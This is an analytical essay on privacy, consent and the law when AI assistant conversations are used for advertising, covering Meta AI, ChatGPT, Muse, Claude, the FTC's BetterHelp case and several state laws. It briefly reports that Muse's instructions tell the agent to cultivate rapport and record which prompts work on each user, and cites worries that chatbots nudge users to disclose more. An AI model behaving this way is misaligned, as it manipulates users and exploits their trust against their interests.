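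In the late-night message from the person whose husband has left, the sleeplessness may count as health, but the separation, the mortgage and the child do not. Meta does not explain whether an excluded topic removes the whole message from advertising or only the part that concerns it. If only that part is removed, Meta could show the writer a refinancing offer on Instagram the next morning without using any health information. OpenAI's policy lists grief, loneliness, relationship distress and serious financial hardship, but it controls only where ads appear. Meta's policy limits what may be used to choose ads, but does not exclude those four topics. A rule against using the topics on OpenAI's list to choose ads would protect the writer better than either company's policy does.

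Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* gives health issues, loan details and career advice as examples of questions that "can be deeply sensitive or personal". Of these, only health is on Meta's list of the subjects it says it won't use for advertising.

Meta says it does not use the seven topics to show people ads, but it makes no such promise about posts and reels in its announcement. Someone who asks about miscarriage might therefore see more reels about it. Meta also tailors ads to what people do on its apps, so if that person watches the reels, it could still target ads based on the same subject. Meta may well prevent this, but the announcement does not mention any such safeguard.

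### What people assumed and what they accept

Christy Harris, Meta's privacy and data-policy manager, told reporters that people already assumed Meta used their chats with the assistant to target ads, but that the company wanted to be transparent and give them "a heads-up". Roytburg reports that Meta called the change a "natural progression" of its personalisation.

Critics assumed the opposite. In EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), 36 organisations told the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on 30 October 2025 that consumers reasonably expect companies not to use private chats to make money from advertising unless they clearly disclose it. Neither side cited a survey on the point. The ChatGPT users in Tran and colleagues' survey rated the statement that their chats would stay private at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is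 neutral, though answers varied widely (standard deviation about 28). Harris is therefore probably right about what many people expect. But the same respondents scored 64 for having privacy concerns about their chats, and people can predict that a company will do something and still object to it. Contextual integrity depends on what people are entitled to expect. If prediction were enough, any practice could become acceptable through the gradual drift that Diamantis fears.

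The 36 organisations asked the FTC to make Meta suspend the policy. They cited a 2020 order that settled an earlier privacy case against Facebook. The order requires the company to assess the privacy risks of each new or modified practice and forbids it from misrepresenting how private it keeps information. The organisations also argued that the policy was deceptive and unfair under the general US consumer protection statute.

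The deception argument is weakened by the fact that Meta announced the change eleven weeks ahead and excluded older chats. The signatories reply that Meta AI had been available since September 2023 and that Meta's public statements had named training, but not advertising, as a use of the conversations. Users had two years to form habits before they learned of the new purpose. The unfairness argument requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. Meta can answer that people may avoid this one by not using Meta AI, but that does not protect people whom others discuss with it. Meta put the policy into effect on the planned date.

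### Separate rules for separate products

Meta has since introduced several privacy protections, mostly for products other than the ordinary Meta AI chat. Incognito Chat, launched in May 2026, does not save messages and processes them in an environment that Meta says it cannot read. Meta's announcement does not mention advertising, but a company that cannot read a conversation cannot use it to choose ads. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026), the feature was still rolling out in mid-August. TechRepublic also reported that a security firm had examined 40 sections of the public logs that are supposed to let outsiders verify the system. The firm found that 30 had never moved past their initial state and the other ten had not been set up. This raises doubts about the verification, but does not show that Meta could read the chats. As with ChatGPT's Temporary Chat, users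 have to think to switch modes before they start typing.

A second change brought more information into the assistant. Meta has long chosen ads using data from other businesses about what people do on their websites. In June, Meta's *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) announced that the company would also use this data to shape people's feeds and its AI's answers. Meta withdrew a setting that let people disconnect the data from their accounts, but kept one that stops it from personalising with the data. *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026) pointed out that the remaining setting does not stop Meta from receiving the data. A purchase elsewhere can now influence an answer, the user can reply with something more personal, and that reply can influence an ad.

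In September 2026, Meta released Muse, an agent that can read a user's email, fill out forms and make purchases. Muse does not share conversations with Meta's ad systems, according to Meta (2026). In *Meta's new motto*, Fried (2026) reported that Meta expects to earn money from Muse by taking a small fee from transactions, and that some of the new privacy protections do not extend to people who use Meta AI through Facebook, Instagram or its own app. The late-night message would therefore stay out of advertising if the writer sent it to Muse but could be used for advertising if they sent it to Meta AI inside Instagram, a difference few people will know about when they choose between the two.

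Muse also shows that a company can run a free assistant, at least for a while, without using the conversations for ads. But its business model still gives the company a reason to steer people towards buying, whether or not an advertiser is involved, because the company earns a fee on each purchase.

### Why notice and choice tend to fail

Companies rely heavily on consent to defend how they use chats. In August 2026, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had consented to its terms of use and privacy policy. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes the company's argument that it tells users in these documents that it may disclose information, including their prompts, to third parties. Under Meta's policy, people don't even click to agree, but receive a notice and continue using the assistant.

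Nissenbaum's 2011 essay on privacy online described a "transparency paradox" that affects both arrangements. A notice that sets out every flow, condition and exception is too long for people to read, but shortening it enough to be read removes the details that would affect their decision. Meta's email to users, as the organisations that wrote to the FTC quote it, contained this sentence: "We'll start using your interactions with AIs to personalize your experiences and ads." The sentence is clear, but it doesn't indicate that debt is included and political views are not, or that the setting for linked accounts makes a difference.

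*Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) compares versions of Instagram's privacy policy for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. The policy that took effect on 16 December 2025 lets Meta use conversations with its AI for advertising outside its own apps, for research and for sharing with law enforcement, among other purposes. It also no longer details the information that Meta uses to decide which ads to show, so even users who read the policy learn less than before about how Meta chooses ads.

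The paradox is not a problem for every user. Someone who talks to Meta AI only about hiking learns everything that matters to them from the short notice. The paradox becomes a problem when a person's decision depends on an exception that the short notice leaves out, and decisions about intimate conversations nearly always do.

Barocas and Nissenbaum pointed out in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014) that companies often discover what data can reveal only after collecting it, so even a better-drafted notice could not list every use in advance. Refusing consent also does not protect a person from inferences based on what other people disclose. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users tell an assistant that they have missed mortgage payments, and the company notices that these users also tend to ask about cheaper groceries, selling a car and getting paid early. It can then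 look for the same pattern among the other 999,000, including people who avoided mentioning their debts. Barocas and Nissenbaum called this the tyranny of the minority, because the few who disclose determine what a company can learn about everyone.

Solove, in *Murky Consent* (2024), argues that most consent in privacy law is a fiction, both in the United States, where silence after a notice counts as agreement, and in Europe, where people must expressly say yes but rarely understand what they are agreeing to. He thinks the law should still recognise consent, but treat most of it as murky, something between a yes and a no, and give it little power. A company that relies on murky consent would get a limited licence to use people's data. It would have to be loyal to those people, avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk, and respect their reasonable expectations.

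Applied to Meta AI, this would probably allow the ad for hiking boots, because a user who had seen the notice and kept chatting would not be greatly surprised by it, and it leaves nobody worse off. It would not allow a lender to target the writer of the late-night message because of what they had said, since choosing that moment to sell a loan is hard to describe as loyal. The result in the lender's case depends almost entirely on the duties rather than on the user's consent.

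### The case for letting people choose

Adults agree to many things they only partly understand, such as surgery, mortgages and marriage, and other people generally respect their decisions. Some people would rather see ads for things they want than for things they don't. Others can't pay for an assistant and would accept almost any ads in exchange for a good one. A rule that overrides their choices treats them as incompetent or replaces their preferences with someone else's. Solove also warned, in a 2013 article on what he called the consent dilemma, that laws meant to protect people from their own privacy choices can deny them the freedom to choose.

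Some evidence suggests that opinions differ enough for this to matter. Tran and colleagues asked whether people would let companies use their chat history to improve product recommendations, which is close to advertising but not the same. The average response was 47 out of 100, statistically indistinguishable from neutral, with a standard deviation of 33. Many respondents must have been quite willing and many others strongly opposed, so a uniform rule in either direction will go against the wishes of many people.

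Barocas and Nissenbaum partly answer the comparison with surgery. A patient can sensibly consent to an operation without understanding it because licensing, professional duties and liability already limit what the surgeon may do. By signing the consent form, the patient waives a few specific protections and keeps the rest. Someone who agrees to a company's data policy often has few such protections. On this view, consent works when decent default rules are in place, so respecting people's choices is a reason to write those rules first.

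The argument from choice is also weaker in Meta's case. It applies to people who had a real alternative, such as someone who could have used Meta AI without the targeting but preferred the ads. Meta does not offer that option. Users can switch to another assistant, so they have some choice, but Meta has built its assistant into apps that people joined years earlier to keep in touch with their families.

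### What is different about an assistant

A web page can track what people do, but an assistant can also ask how they feel and follow up on their answers. The linguist Emily Bender told Roytburg that chatbots create an "illusion of privacy", and worried that a company that earns money from disclosures will have its chatbot nudge people to disclose more. Nobody has shown that Meta AI does this. But users who consent before a conversation cannot know how much the company's own software will help to draw out of them.

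Meta's newer product, Muse, suggests how strong the temptation to use chats for advertising could become. A Time reporter who reviewed Muse's internal instructions found that they tell the agent to strengthen its relationship with the user, notice inside jokes, infer goals the user has not stated, and record which kinds of prompts work best on that person (*Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You*, 2026). Meta did not dispute the findings, but says that none of this reaches its advertising system. If Meta changed that policy without asking users again, it would be treating their earlier agreement to be remembered as agreement to advertising.

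Consent also depends on whether people picture the assistant as a conversation partner or as a company holding data. Taheri and colleagues' interviewees distinguished between these two recipients. Someone who answers a chatbot's gentle question late at night is presumably picturing a conversation partner. Even if their willingness to answer counts as consent, it covers only sharing the information with that partner, not with the company.

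Naidu found that under Instagram's revised policy, the platform also collects what others tell Meta's AI about a user. Facebook made the same change on 28 December 2025 (Naidu, 2025, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*). If the husband in the late-night message has an Instagram account, Meta has collected his wife's description of him from a conversation he has never seen. Neither change shows that Meta selects ads for one person based on what another has said, but his lack of consent would not prevent Meta from doing so.

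The problem is even clearer with Muse, which keeps pages on the people its users mention. Time found that these pages record how people met, what they quarrel about, and the "tensions and alliances" in a group of friends, including friends who have never used Muse. In November 2026 the attorney general of Montana announced that he was leading a multi-state investigation into Muse, with a formal demand for documents. According to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), the demand covers all of Meta's uses of Muse users' data, as well as the creation of any page "for every person in the user's life". Meta could not practically ask the people its users mention for consent, because it would first have to tell them that a friend had been talking about them.

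### What the survey measured

Tran and colleagues' survey gives the most direct evidence on whether consent changes what people accept. Each scenario included a request for consent in advance, a notice that the data had been collected, or no notice. From the 9,000 ratings, the researchers estimated how much consent, notice and the other features changed a scenario's appropriateness score, on a scale from 0 to 100.

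| Change to the scenario | Estimated change in appropriateness |
|---|---|
| Informed, instead of asked for consent | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Not informed, instead of asked for consent | −4.2 |
| Identifying details left in, instead of removed | −2.0 |
| Conversations not anonymised, instead of anonymised | −1.4 |
| Purpose is personalised advertising, instead of improving users' experience with AI | −0.7 (not significant) |

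These effects are small. The model's estimates add up to a score of about 34 when a big technology company receives all of someone's chats for personalised advertising without any safeguards, and about 42 with every safeguard in place. Consent and anonymity together make people disapprove somewhat less, but the average stays below the neutral point of 50.

It is also odd that scenarios in which people were told scored as well as those in which they were asked. This might favor Meta, which did tell people. But respondents may have thought that a request for consent usually amounts to no more than a notice, which would support Solove. The wording also matters, because respondents read that they had been asked for consent, not that they had given it. A scenario in which they had consented freely and after thought might have scored much higher.

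The 95% confidence interval for the advertising estimate runs from about −3 to +1.6, which rules out a large penalty. The survey therefore doesn't support the idea that people object to advertising more than to other uses of their chats. They seem to dislike all of these uses. Respondents were even less willing to have their chat history used on social media, averaging 27 for letting it affect the popularity of their posts and 33 for content moderation. The researchers conclude that people prefer to keep their chats separate from their social networks, but Meta's policy joins the two.

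The survey is limited because it recorded how Americans from an online panel, with men, Democrats and graduates overrepresented, reacted to imagined transfers to outsiders. People may also accept what they say they would refuse. The same respondents gave an average score of only 25 to giving access to their email in exchange for a premium chatbot subscription worth $200 a month. Yet Muse, which can read a user's email, reached first place in the US App Store and more than five million downloads within about a month. Nobody could have predicted that popularity from the average score, though the two need not conflict, since a small share of Americans can account for five million downloads and not all of them will have connected their inboxes.

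Downloads, like ratings, don't prove that people accept a service's practices. People may use a service despite a practice they think is wrong, because it is useful or because their friends are there. In Nissenbaum's test of contextual integrity, the norms people state are evidence for the first stage, which is whether a new flow of information breaks with what people expect. They can't settle the second stage, which is whether the flow serves the purposes for which people talk to the assistant. Majority opinion would not make it right to sell the late-night message to lenders, or wrong to show someone an advert for boots.

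### Advertising that people do not notice

Being able to withdraw consent is of little use to people who don't notice the advertising. Tang, Sun and colleagues examined this in an experiment first published in 2024 as *GenAI Advertising* and later retitled *Ads that Talk Back*. They built a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into its answers, and compared the reactions of 179 participants who used different versions of it. Participants had trouble detecting the ads and even preferred the answers that contained hidden ones. Few used the advertising disclosure provided, and those who wanted to change their advertising settings tended to type the request to the chatbot. By August 2025, a congressional letter to Meta about its chatbots had cited the experiment (Senator Schatz's office, 2025).

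Neither Meta nor OpenAI advertises in this way. OpenAI puts a labelled box under the answer, and Meta shows the ad elsewhere, so the result does not apply directly to them. But Meta's arrangement may be harder to notice in one respect, because users can see that an Instagram ad is an ad, but nothing in it has to reveal that a conversation prompted it. A person could see a refinancing offer the day after a conversation and assume it was a coincidence.

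In this experiment, people liked the answers better when they did not know that advertising had influenced them, so their satisfaction is very weak evidence of whether they would have agreed to that influence. This also bears on the figures that companies publish, such as OpenAI's report that its ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust.

### What valid consent would need

To get users' genuine agreement to the use of intimate conversations for advertising, a company would have to ask separately from the terms of service and before the use began, so that agreeing to use the assistant did not mean agreeing to the ads. People would have to be able to withdraw consent later, and withdrawal would have to cover labels the company had already inferred as well as future chats. Typing "don't use this for ads" should be enough, judging by what participants in the experiment tried to do.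 People who refuse should still be able to use the service. European law sets similar conditions.

Companies could meet the last condition and still show ads in a free assistant, as long as the ads don't use anything the person has said. Such ads would presumably earn less, but the company would lose only the extra revenue that comes from knowing about, say, a divorce.

None of the services in Zoltan's comparison clearly meets all of these conditions, and Meta AI meets none. ChatGPT comes closer on past chats, because users can stop them from being used for ads and still keep the free plan. But where OpenAI offers this personalisation, it is on by default, without users being asked. To keep the current chat out of advertising, they have to pay, accept lower limits, or remember to open a Temporary Chat. Microsoft's Copilot also lets users switch off personalised ads, which can otherwise draw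 on chat history and memories. Google's Gemini app shows no ads yet, and by default its chats are not used for ads elsewhere. Zoltan advises Gemini users not to connect their chats to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. If connecting them also lets Google use the chats for advertising, users are consenting to the ads as part of a choice about features.

Even a service that met every condition would have permission only from the person typing. The writer of the late-night message could give separate, revocable consent to ads based on their own insomnia, but could not consent for their husband. A parent can often consent for a child, but a parent asking how to comfort a ten-year-old is probably not also deciding what sellers should know about that child.

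### Ruling the flow out

Anthropic, by contrast, pledged in February 2026 to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertising. Its announcement, *Claude is a space to think*, gave the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. Anthropic argued that an assistant without advertising would look into the possible causes, while one that depended on advertising would also have a reason to consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something. It added that even ads shown separately from the answers would spoil Claude as a place to think or work.

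This argument rests on the purposes of the conversation, as Nissenbaum recommends, and does not depend on what users would agree to. Keeping ads out of Claude also protects the husband and the child without requiring their consent, because no information about them flows to advertisers' systems. However, a person who would gladly accept ads in return for more free messages cannot have that from Claude.

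Anthropic's pledge is a company's promise, not a law. Anthropic said it would explain why if it ever had to revisit the decision. It also said it was interested in having Claude make purchases for users, and if it ever took a share of those sales, it would face the same temptation Meta faces with Muse.

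## BetterHelp and health privacy law in the United States

Breaking a promise like Anthropic's can have legal consequences in the United States, where the FTC can act against companies that mislead people about what they do with personal information. In 2023 it did so against BetterHelp, an online counselling service. According to the FTC, BetterHelp told people that their answers to a mental health questionnaire would stay private, but used them for advertising. Its customers expected a human therapist to read what they wrote, but they disclosed much the same things that people now tell AI assistants.

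### What BetterHelp promised

According to the FTC's complaint, which Clym's *FTC Settles Charges For Use Of Sensitive Data For Advertising* reproduces, BetterHelp's website sent each visitor straight into a questionnaire. It asked whether they felt overwhelming sadness or grief, whether they had thought they would be better off dead, whether they took medication, and whether they had been in therapy before. From at least August 2017 to December 2020, the question about medication came with an assurance that "any information provided in this questionnaire will stay private between you and your counselor". BetterHelp then narrowed "any information" to "this information", and a month later to "your health information". It removed the sentence in October 2021. On its sister sites for Christians, LGBTQ people and teenagers, the company also promised to keep email addresses "strictly private".

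BetterHelp was eventually more candid in its privacy policy. From September 2019 the policy stated that the company might use health information for advertising, and a year later it added that the company might also disclose the information for that purpose. But BetterHelp linked to the policy in small, faint type at the bottom of the page, while it displayed the assurances prominently in large type.

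### What the advertising platforms received

To find new customers, BetterHelp wanted to reach people who had started its questionnaire and left, and strangers who resembled its existing customers. According to the FTC, it gave four advertising companies the following information to do this.

| Recipient | What BetterHelp sent | When |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Lists of over 7 million email addresses, of which Facebook matched more than 4 million to accounts | 2017–2018 |
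| Facebook | The fact that over 1.5 million people had been in therapy before | November 2018 – March 2020 |
| Facebook | The "good" or "fair" financial status of over 3.5 million people | October 2018 – November 2020 |
| Snapchat | Email and IP addresses of about 5.6 million visitors | January 2019 |
| Criteo | Email addresses of over 70,000 visitors, including some from the Christian and LGBTQ sites | July 2018 – January 2019 |
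| Pinterest | Visitors' email addresses | August 2019 – September 2020 |

BetterHelp used the lists for the kind of customer-list matching that OpenAI now offers. Pixels on BetterHelp's pages notified Facebook when someone gave a particular answer to the questionnaire.

BetterHelp disguised some of this information, with little effect. It hashed the email addresses, which would have hidden them from a thief, but Facebook could match the hashes to its own users, and BetterHelp sent them for that purpose. BetterHelp also gave the answers neutral code names, so that "yes, I have been in therapy" reached Facebook as "AddToWishlist". But the company had put a junior marketing analyst, a recent graduate, in charge of its Facebook advertising, and the analyst then told a Facebook employee what the code meant.

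The FTC treated even an email address as health information. BetterHelp collected addresses only from people seeking therapy, so anyone who received its list learned that everyone on it had sought therapy. Contextual integrity explains why the FTC was right, since an address that reveals little by itself reveals a good deal when a therapy company sends it.

### Broken promises and likely injury

The FTC relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, because it has no general privacy statute to enforce. A practice is deceptive if it misleads people, by statement or omission, about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Six of the eight counts against BetterHelp alleged deception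 and two alleged unfairness.

Deception was easy to argue because BetterHelp had made so many assurances. If it had made none, and had stated at the top of the questionnaire that it would send the answers to Facebook, those six counts would mostly have disappeared. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, which does little to protect its users.

An unfairness claim requires injury but not a broken promise. The FTC pointed to stigma, distress, and possible effects on people's jobs, housing and insurance. It also argued that customers had overpaid, since the price of $60 to $90 a week included a premium for privacy they did not get. Users of a free assistant could not argue that they had overpaid. The FTC called the injuries unavoidable because BetterHelp had concealed what it was doing, so even the unfairness counts relied on the deception.

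In one of its unfairness counts, the FTC alleged that it was unfair in itself for BetterHelp to collect, use and disclose health information without first getting "affirmative express consent." If courts accepted this as a general rule, a company would need users to opt in before it passed health information from their conversations with an AI assistant to advertisers, even if it had never promised confidentiality. But BetterHelp settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on the point, and the count concerned disclosure to other companies as well as BetterHelp's own use of the information.

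This makes the published promises of companies that run assistants important. OpenAI tells users that advertisers never see their chats. If that were false, the FTC would have a case much like the one against BetterHelp. If it is true, and OpenAI openly states that it uses conversations to select advertisements, the FTC would have to prove that the selection itself is likely to injure people. It might be able to prove this for an advertisement offering a ruinous loan to someone in distress, but it would have difficulty doing so for a mattress advertisement.

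### An order that consent cannot unlock

BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds to people who paid for counselling between August 2017 and December 2020. The FTC described this as its first action to return money to consumers whose health data had been compromised. The sum equals about four days of the company's 2021 revenue, which was over $720 million.

The restrictions in the FTC's settlement with BetterHelp matter more than the payment. The *Decision and Order* forbids BetterHelp to disclose "treatment information" to third parties for advertising, a term that covers diagnoses, prescriptions, questionnaire answers and anything BetterHelp infers from them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in *FTC Announces Settlement with BetterHelp for Disclosing Consumers' Health Information* (2023) that the company may not disclose people's information for targeted advertising even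 if they consent. For most other disclosures to third parties, consent is enough, but BetterHelp must ask for it separately from its terms and privacy policy, and may not infer it from someone closing a banner. The FTC made the order final in July 2023, and each violation can cost BetterHelp up to $50,120.

The FTC thus decided that a user's permission should make no difference for one kind of information flow. Its conclusion is close to Nissenbaum's, though it did not explain the decision in her terms.

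The order bans disclosure to third parties, a term that excludes BetterHelp itself and contractors that work only on its instructions, so it does not restrict the company's own use of the information. BetterHelp needed Facebook to find its customers, but OpenAI and Meta each own both an assistant and an advertising system. Either could obey an identical order and still choose advertisements based on what people had typed about their health.

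The FTC brought similar cases against two other companies. In February 2023 it accused GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, of sending information about users' medicines and conditions to Facebook, Google and others after promising not to. GoodRx paid a $1.5 million civil penalty because the FTC also relied on a rule that requires certain holders of health records to report breaches, and it counted unauthorised sharing as a breach. In 2024 the FTC accused Cerebral, a telehealth company, of sharing the information of nearly 3.2 million people through tracking tools from companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. The FTC's chair at the time described the Cerebral order as a ban on using any health information for most advertising, which is broader than a ban on disclosing it. BetterHelp, GoodRx and Cerebral all sold health services and had made assurances about privacy,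 so a general-purpose assistant that admits to targeting ads is a harder case.

### Why HIPAA does not cover most chats

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) binds health care providers, health insurers, the clearing houses that process medical bills, and the contractors that handle patients' information for them, though many Americans assume it protects whatever they reveal about their health. OpenAI and Meta are none of these when they answer a member of the public. HIPAA therefore protects the remark about sleep in the late-night message if the writer sends it to a doctor through a clinic's website, but not if they send it to ChatGPT.

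A therapy company can be partly outside HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The FTC found that HIPAA did not apply to hundreds of BetterHelp's therapists, and that the company did not know which ones. BetterHelp displayed HIPAA seals on its pages for seven years, though no government agency or other outside body had checked its compliance.

If HIPAA did apply to a chat, it would tightly restrict advertising. Its Privacy Rule requires a patient's written authorization before a provider or insurer uses their health information for marketing, with narrow exceptions such as face-to-face conversations and gifts of little value. If another company is paying for the marketing, the authorization must disclose the payment. A provider generally cannot refuse to treat someone who won't sign. If a hospital hired an AI company to run an assistant for its patients, the AI company would become the hospital's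 contractor and could not use a patient's remark about sleep to promote a drug company's sleeping tablets unless the patient had signed an authorization. HIPAA would not impose these limits if the AI company offered the same model to the public on its own website.

Whether HIPAA protects health information depends on who receives it, and hardly at all on how intimate it is. That made sense when people shared intimate details about their health mainly with doctors.

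### Washington's My Health My Data Act

The Washington State Legislature passed the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) to fill this gap. Lawmakers found that residents expect HIPAA to protect their health data, but that it does not cover many apps and websites. The act applies to companies that do business in Washington or target consumers there, and protects residents and anyone else whose health data a company collects in the state.

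Washington's My Health My Data Act defines consumer health data as personal information that a company can reasonably link to someone and that "identifies the consumer's past, present, or future physical or mental health status". Its examples include symptoms, bodily functions, medication, the fact that someone is looking for care, and health information that a company infers from other data. So if a system labels a user a poor sleeper because they chat at four every morning, that label is consumer health data, even if the user never mentions insomnia.

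A company may collect this data only if the person consents for a specified purpose, or if it needs the data to provide something the person has asked for. The act defines "collect" to include inferring and "otherwise" processing data, so it covers conduct that the BetterHelp order does not. An assistant needs the remark about sleeplessness to answer the late-night message, so it may process the remark for that purpose without asking for consent. Using the remark to choose an advertisement is a separate act of processing, and the writer did not ask for an advertisement. The company could show the writer an advertisement unrelated to their health, so it would have a weak argument that this processing is necessary because advertising pays for the service.

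The company would then need the user's consent. Under the act, a user does not consent by accepting general terms of use, continuing past a notice, or agreeing through a deceptive design. In its request, the company must explain specifically how it will use the data and how the user can withdraw consent. It needs separate consent to share the data with another company. Neither OpenAI's default of switching personalization on nor Meta's notice would meet this standard for health information, although Meta says it leaves health out of its advertising.

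Selling the data requires a signed document that names the buyer and the seller, specifies the data, and explains what the buyer will do with it. The document expires after a year, and the company may not make its service conditional on a signature. *The Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023), a critical guide by the privacy law firm Hintze Law, concludes that these requirements effectively prohibit sales, including third-party targeted advertising that counts as a sale. That seems right, since hardly anyone would sign a form to let a named mattress company learn how they sleep. An AI company that chooses the advertisements itself and reports only totals to the mattress company would probably not be selling data, though it would still need consent to collect it.

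The Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* explains that any violation of the act automatically violates the state's consumer protection law, which both the attorney general and private individuals can enforce. However, an individual who sues under that law must show an injury to their business or property. Someone who paid for a useless sleep remedy could perhaps show this, but someone who was merely upset to see it advertised could not.

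### Whether the definition takes in trivia

Hintze Law objects that the act covers a "very wide (and ill defined)" range of data. Almost anything can bear on health, including groceries, shoes and bedtimes. Requiring a shop to get special consent to remember that a customer bought deodorant would give people another consent request without protecting anything of value.

The attorney general's office says that a purchase of deodorant or toilet paper is ordinarily not consumer health data, while the records of an app that tracks someone's perspiration or digestion are. Ordinary purchases can also produce health data if a company uses them to infer something about a shopper's health. The office gives the example of a retailer that, according to media reports in 2012, assigned shoppers a "pregnancy prediction score" based on what they bought. The score is health data, though the sales records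 would not be if the retailer had never drawn such a conclusion from them.

This answer works well for shops but is less complete for assistants, because people often tell an assistant why they want a product. A shopper who would buy deodorant without comment may tell an assistant that they need a stronger one because they wake up drenched every night. Under the Washington act, even a sore knee mentioned while shopping for running shoes is probably health data, with no inference needed. ChatGPT's placement rule disregards such passing references, but the act has no equivalent rule.

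How much this matters depends on what the definition is used for. If it only means that a company must ask before using information about a shopper's knee to choose an advertisement, a mistake does little harm, because the shopper just sees an advertisement for shoes instead of a knee brace. It is therefore sensible to make the definition too broad in a rule that only limits how information is used for advertising.

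But the Washington definition also governs collection, where its breadth causes more problems. A company may process health data without consent only to provide what "the consumer to whom such consumer health data relates" has requested. When a woman asks an assistant about her husband's chest pains, the data relates to the husband, who hasn't requested anything. Read literally, the act would require his consent before the assistant could answer. A court would probably avoid that result, and the wording does at least take the husband into account, which ordinary consent does not. Still, companies that face private lawsuits over an uncertain definition are likely to respond with more consent requests, which people will click through as they do now.

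### Utah's ban on targeting from user input

Utah took the opposite approach, with a strict rule for a narrow class of products, mental health chatbots. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, a supplier of such a chatbot "may not use a Utah user's input" to "determine whether to display an ...", choose the product or category to advertise, or "customize how an advertisement is presented".

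This is almost purely a use rule. A supplier may still put advertisements in the conversation if it labels them clearly and discloses who is paying. It may not use anything the user has typed, however long ago, to choose advertisements, and the wording is not limited to those shown inside the chat. The ban applies whether or not the input is about health, so nobody has to decide whether a mention of a sore knee counts as health information. It also has no exception for consent. A separate provision forbids the supplier from selling users' input or sharing it with third parties, with limited exceptions for health information.

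The law lets a supplier use the user's input to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself, so a therapy app could offer its premium plan to someone who describes a bad night. The advertising rules also make an exception for recommending a licensed professional, even a particular one. This is sensible, because a chatbot should be able to send a suicidal person to a therapist, but the exception does not distinguish between a recommendation made for the user's sake and one that a therapist has paid for.

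Its main limit is the definition of a mental health chatbot. The product must use generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. In addition, either the supplier must represent that the product can provide therapy or help with mental health conditions, or "a reasonable person would believe" that it can. An app sold as a digital therapist qualifies. ChatGPT might too, since some people who use it for mental health support presumably believe that it can help. But a court could easily read the definition as covering only products built for therapy. Protection therefore weakens as assistants become more general, even though people tell general assistants the same things.

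Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the law and can impose fines of up to $2,500 for each violation. If each advertisement counted as a separate violation, a large company's fines would add up quickly.

### Healthline and the limits of a disclosed purpose

California's attorney general addressed intimate information through a different law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). In July 2025, Healthline Media, which publishes health articles online, agreed to pay $1.55 million over alleged violations of the act. Kelley Drye's *California AG focuses on contracts, opt-outs, and consumer disclosures in Healthline settlement* (2025) called it the largest CCPA settlement to date. Some of the allegations were routine, such as opt-outs that did not work, but the important one concerned the titles of articles.

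Healthline sent article titles to advertisers and their vendors along with data about the reader. According to Inside Privacy's *California Attorney General Announces $1.55M CCPA Settlement with Healthline.com*, one title was "Newly Diagnosed with HIV? Important Things to Know." A recipient could add the likely diagnosis to its profile of the reader. The attorney general alleged that this sharing breached purpose limitation, the principle that a company may use personal information only for the purpose it was collected for or a compatible one.

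Healthline's privacy policy did mention targeted advertising. But IAPP's *California enforcement shows the continued importance of consumer expectations* quotes the attorney general's argument that relying on a brief mention in a policy to share intimate data "may be unlawful when consumers would not expect that to happen". Even a detailed disclosure may not be enough if the data is used for a purpose substantially different from what people reasonably expect.

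California's regulations list five factors for judging those expectations: the relationship between the consumer and the business, the type and amount of information, its source and how the business collects it, how clearly the business discloses the purpose, and how apparent the involvement of other companies is. These factors overlap heavily with Nissenbaum's parameters of recipient, information type and transmission principle. These regulations come closest to contextual integrity of the American laws that apply to assistants.

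It is also vulnerable to the gradual change in expectations that Diamantis predicts. The word "reasonable" gives a court some room to resist that change, but the Healthline case ended in a settlement, so it did not establish how much.

The Healthline case differs from an assistant's advertising because Healthline sent information to third parties. In AdExchanger's *The Record CCPA Fine Against Healthline Should Be A Wake-Up Call*, Julie Rubash, general counsel of the privacy software company Sourcepoint, describes the remedy as a ban on sharing article titles that imply health conditions with third parties. Purpose limitation, however, also covers a company's own uses. A person reading about HIV may be a student or a worried friend, while a person who tells an assistant "I was diagnosed on Tuesday" has removed that doubt, so if a title is too intimate to use in this way, the statement surely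 is too.

### New statutes in 2026

Many state legislatures took up bills on chatbots in 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) reported in March that some bills would ban the sale of chat logs or the use of people's input for advertising. By mid-2026, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), legislators had introduced over 280 bills on AI in health care and related areas, and 29 had become law. Seven states had enacted requirements for consumer chatbots, many of which covered mental health.

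The new laws may be easier for individuals to enforce. IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate* reports that Washington's 2026 chatbot law lets people sue in the same way as My Health My Data does. Oregon's SB 1546, which was about to become law when the article appeared, adds statutory damages, a sum fixed by law that a person can claim without proving what they lost. A user who was upset but lost no money could then claim damages, though only for breaches of the duties in the Oregon law. Both laws concern "companion" chatbots, which could include a general assistant designed to build a relationship with its users.

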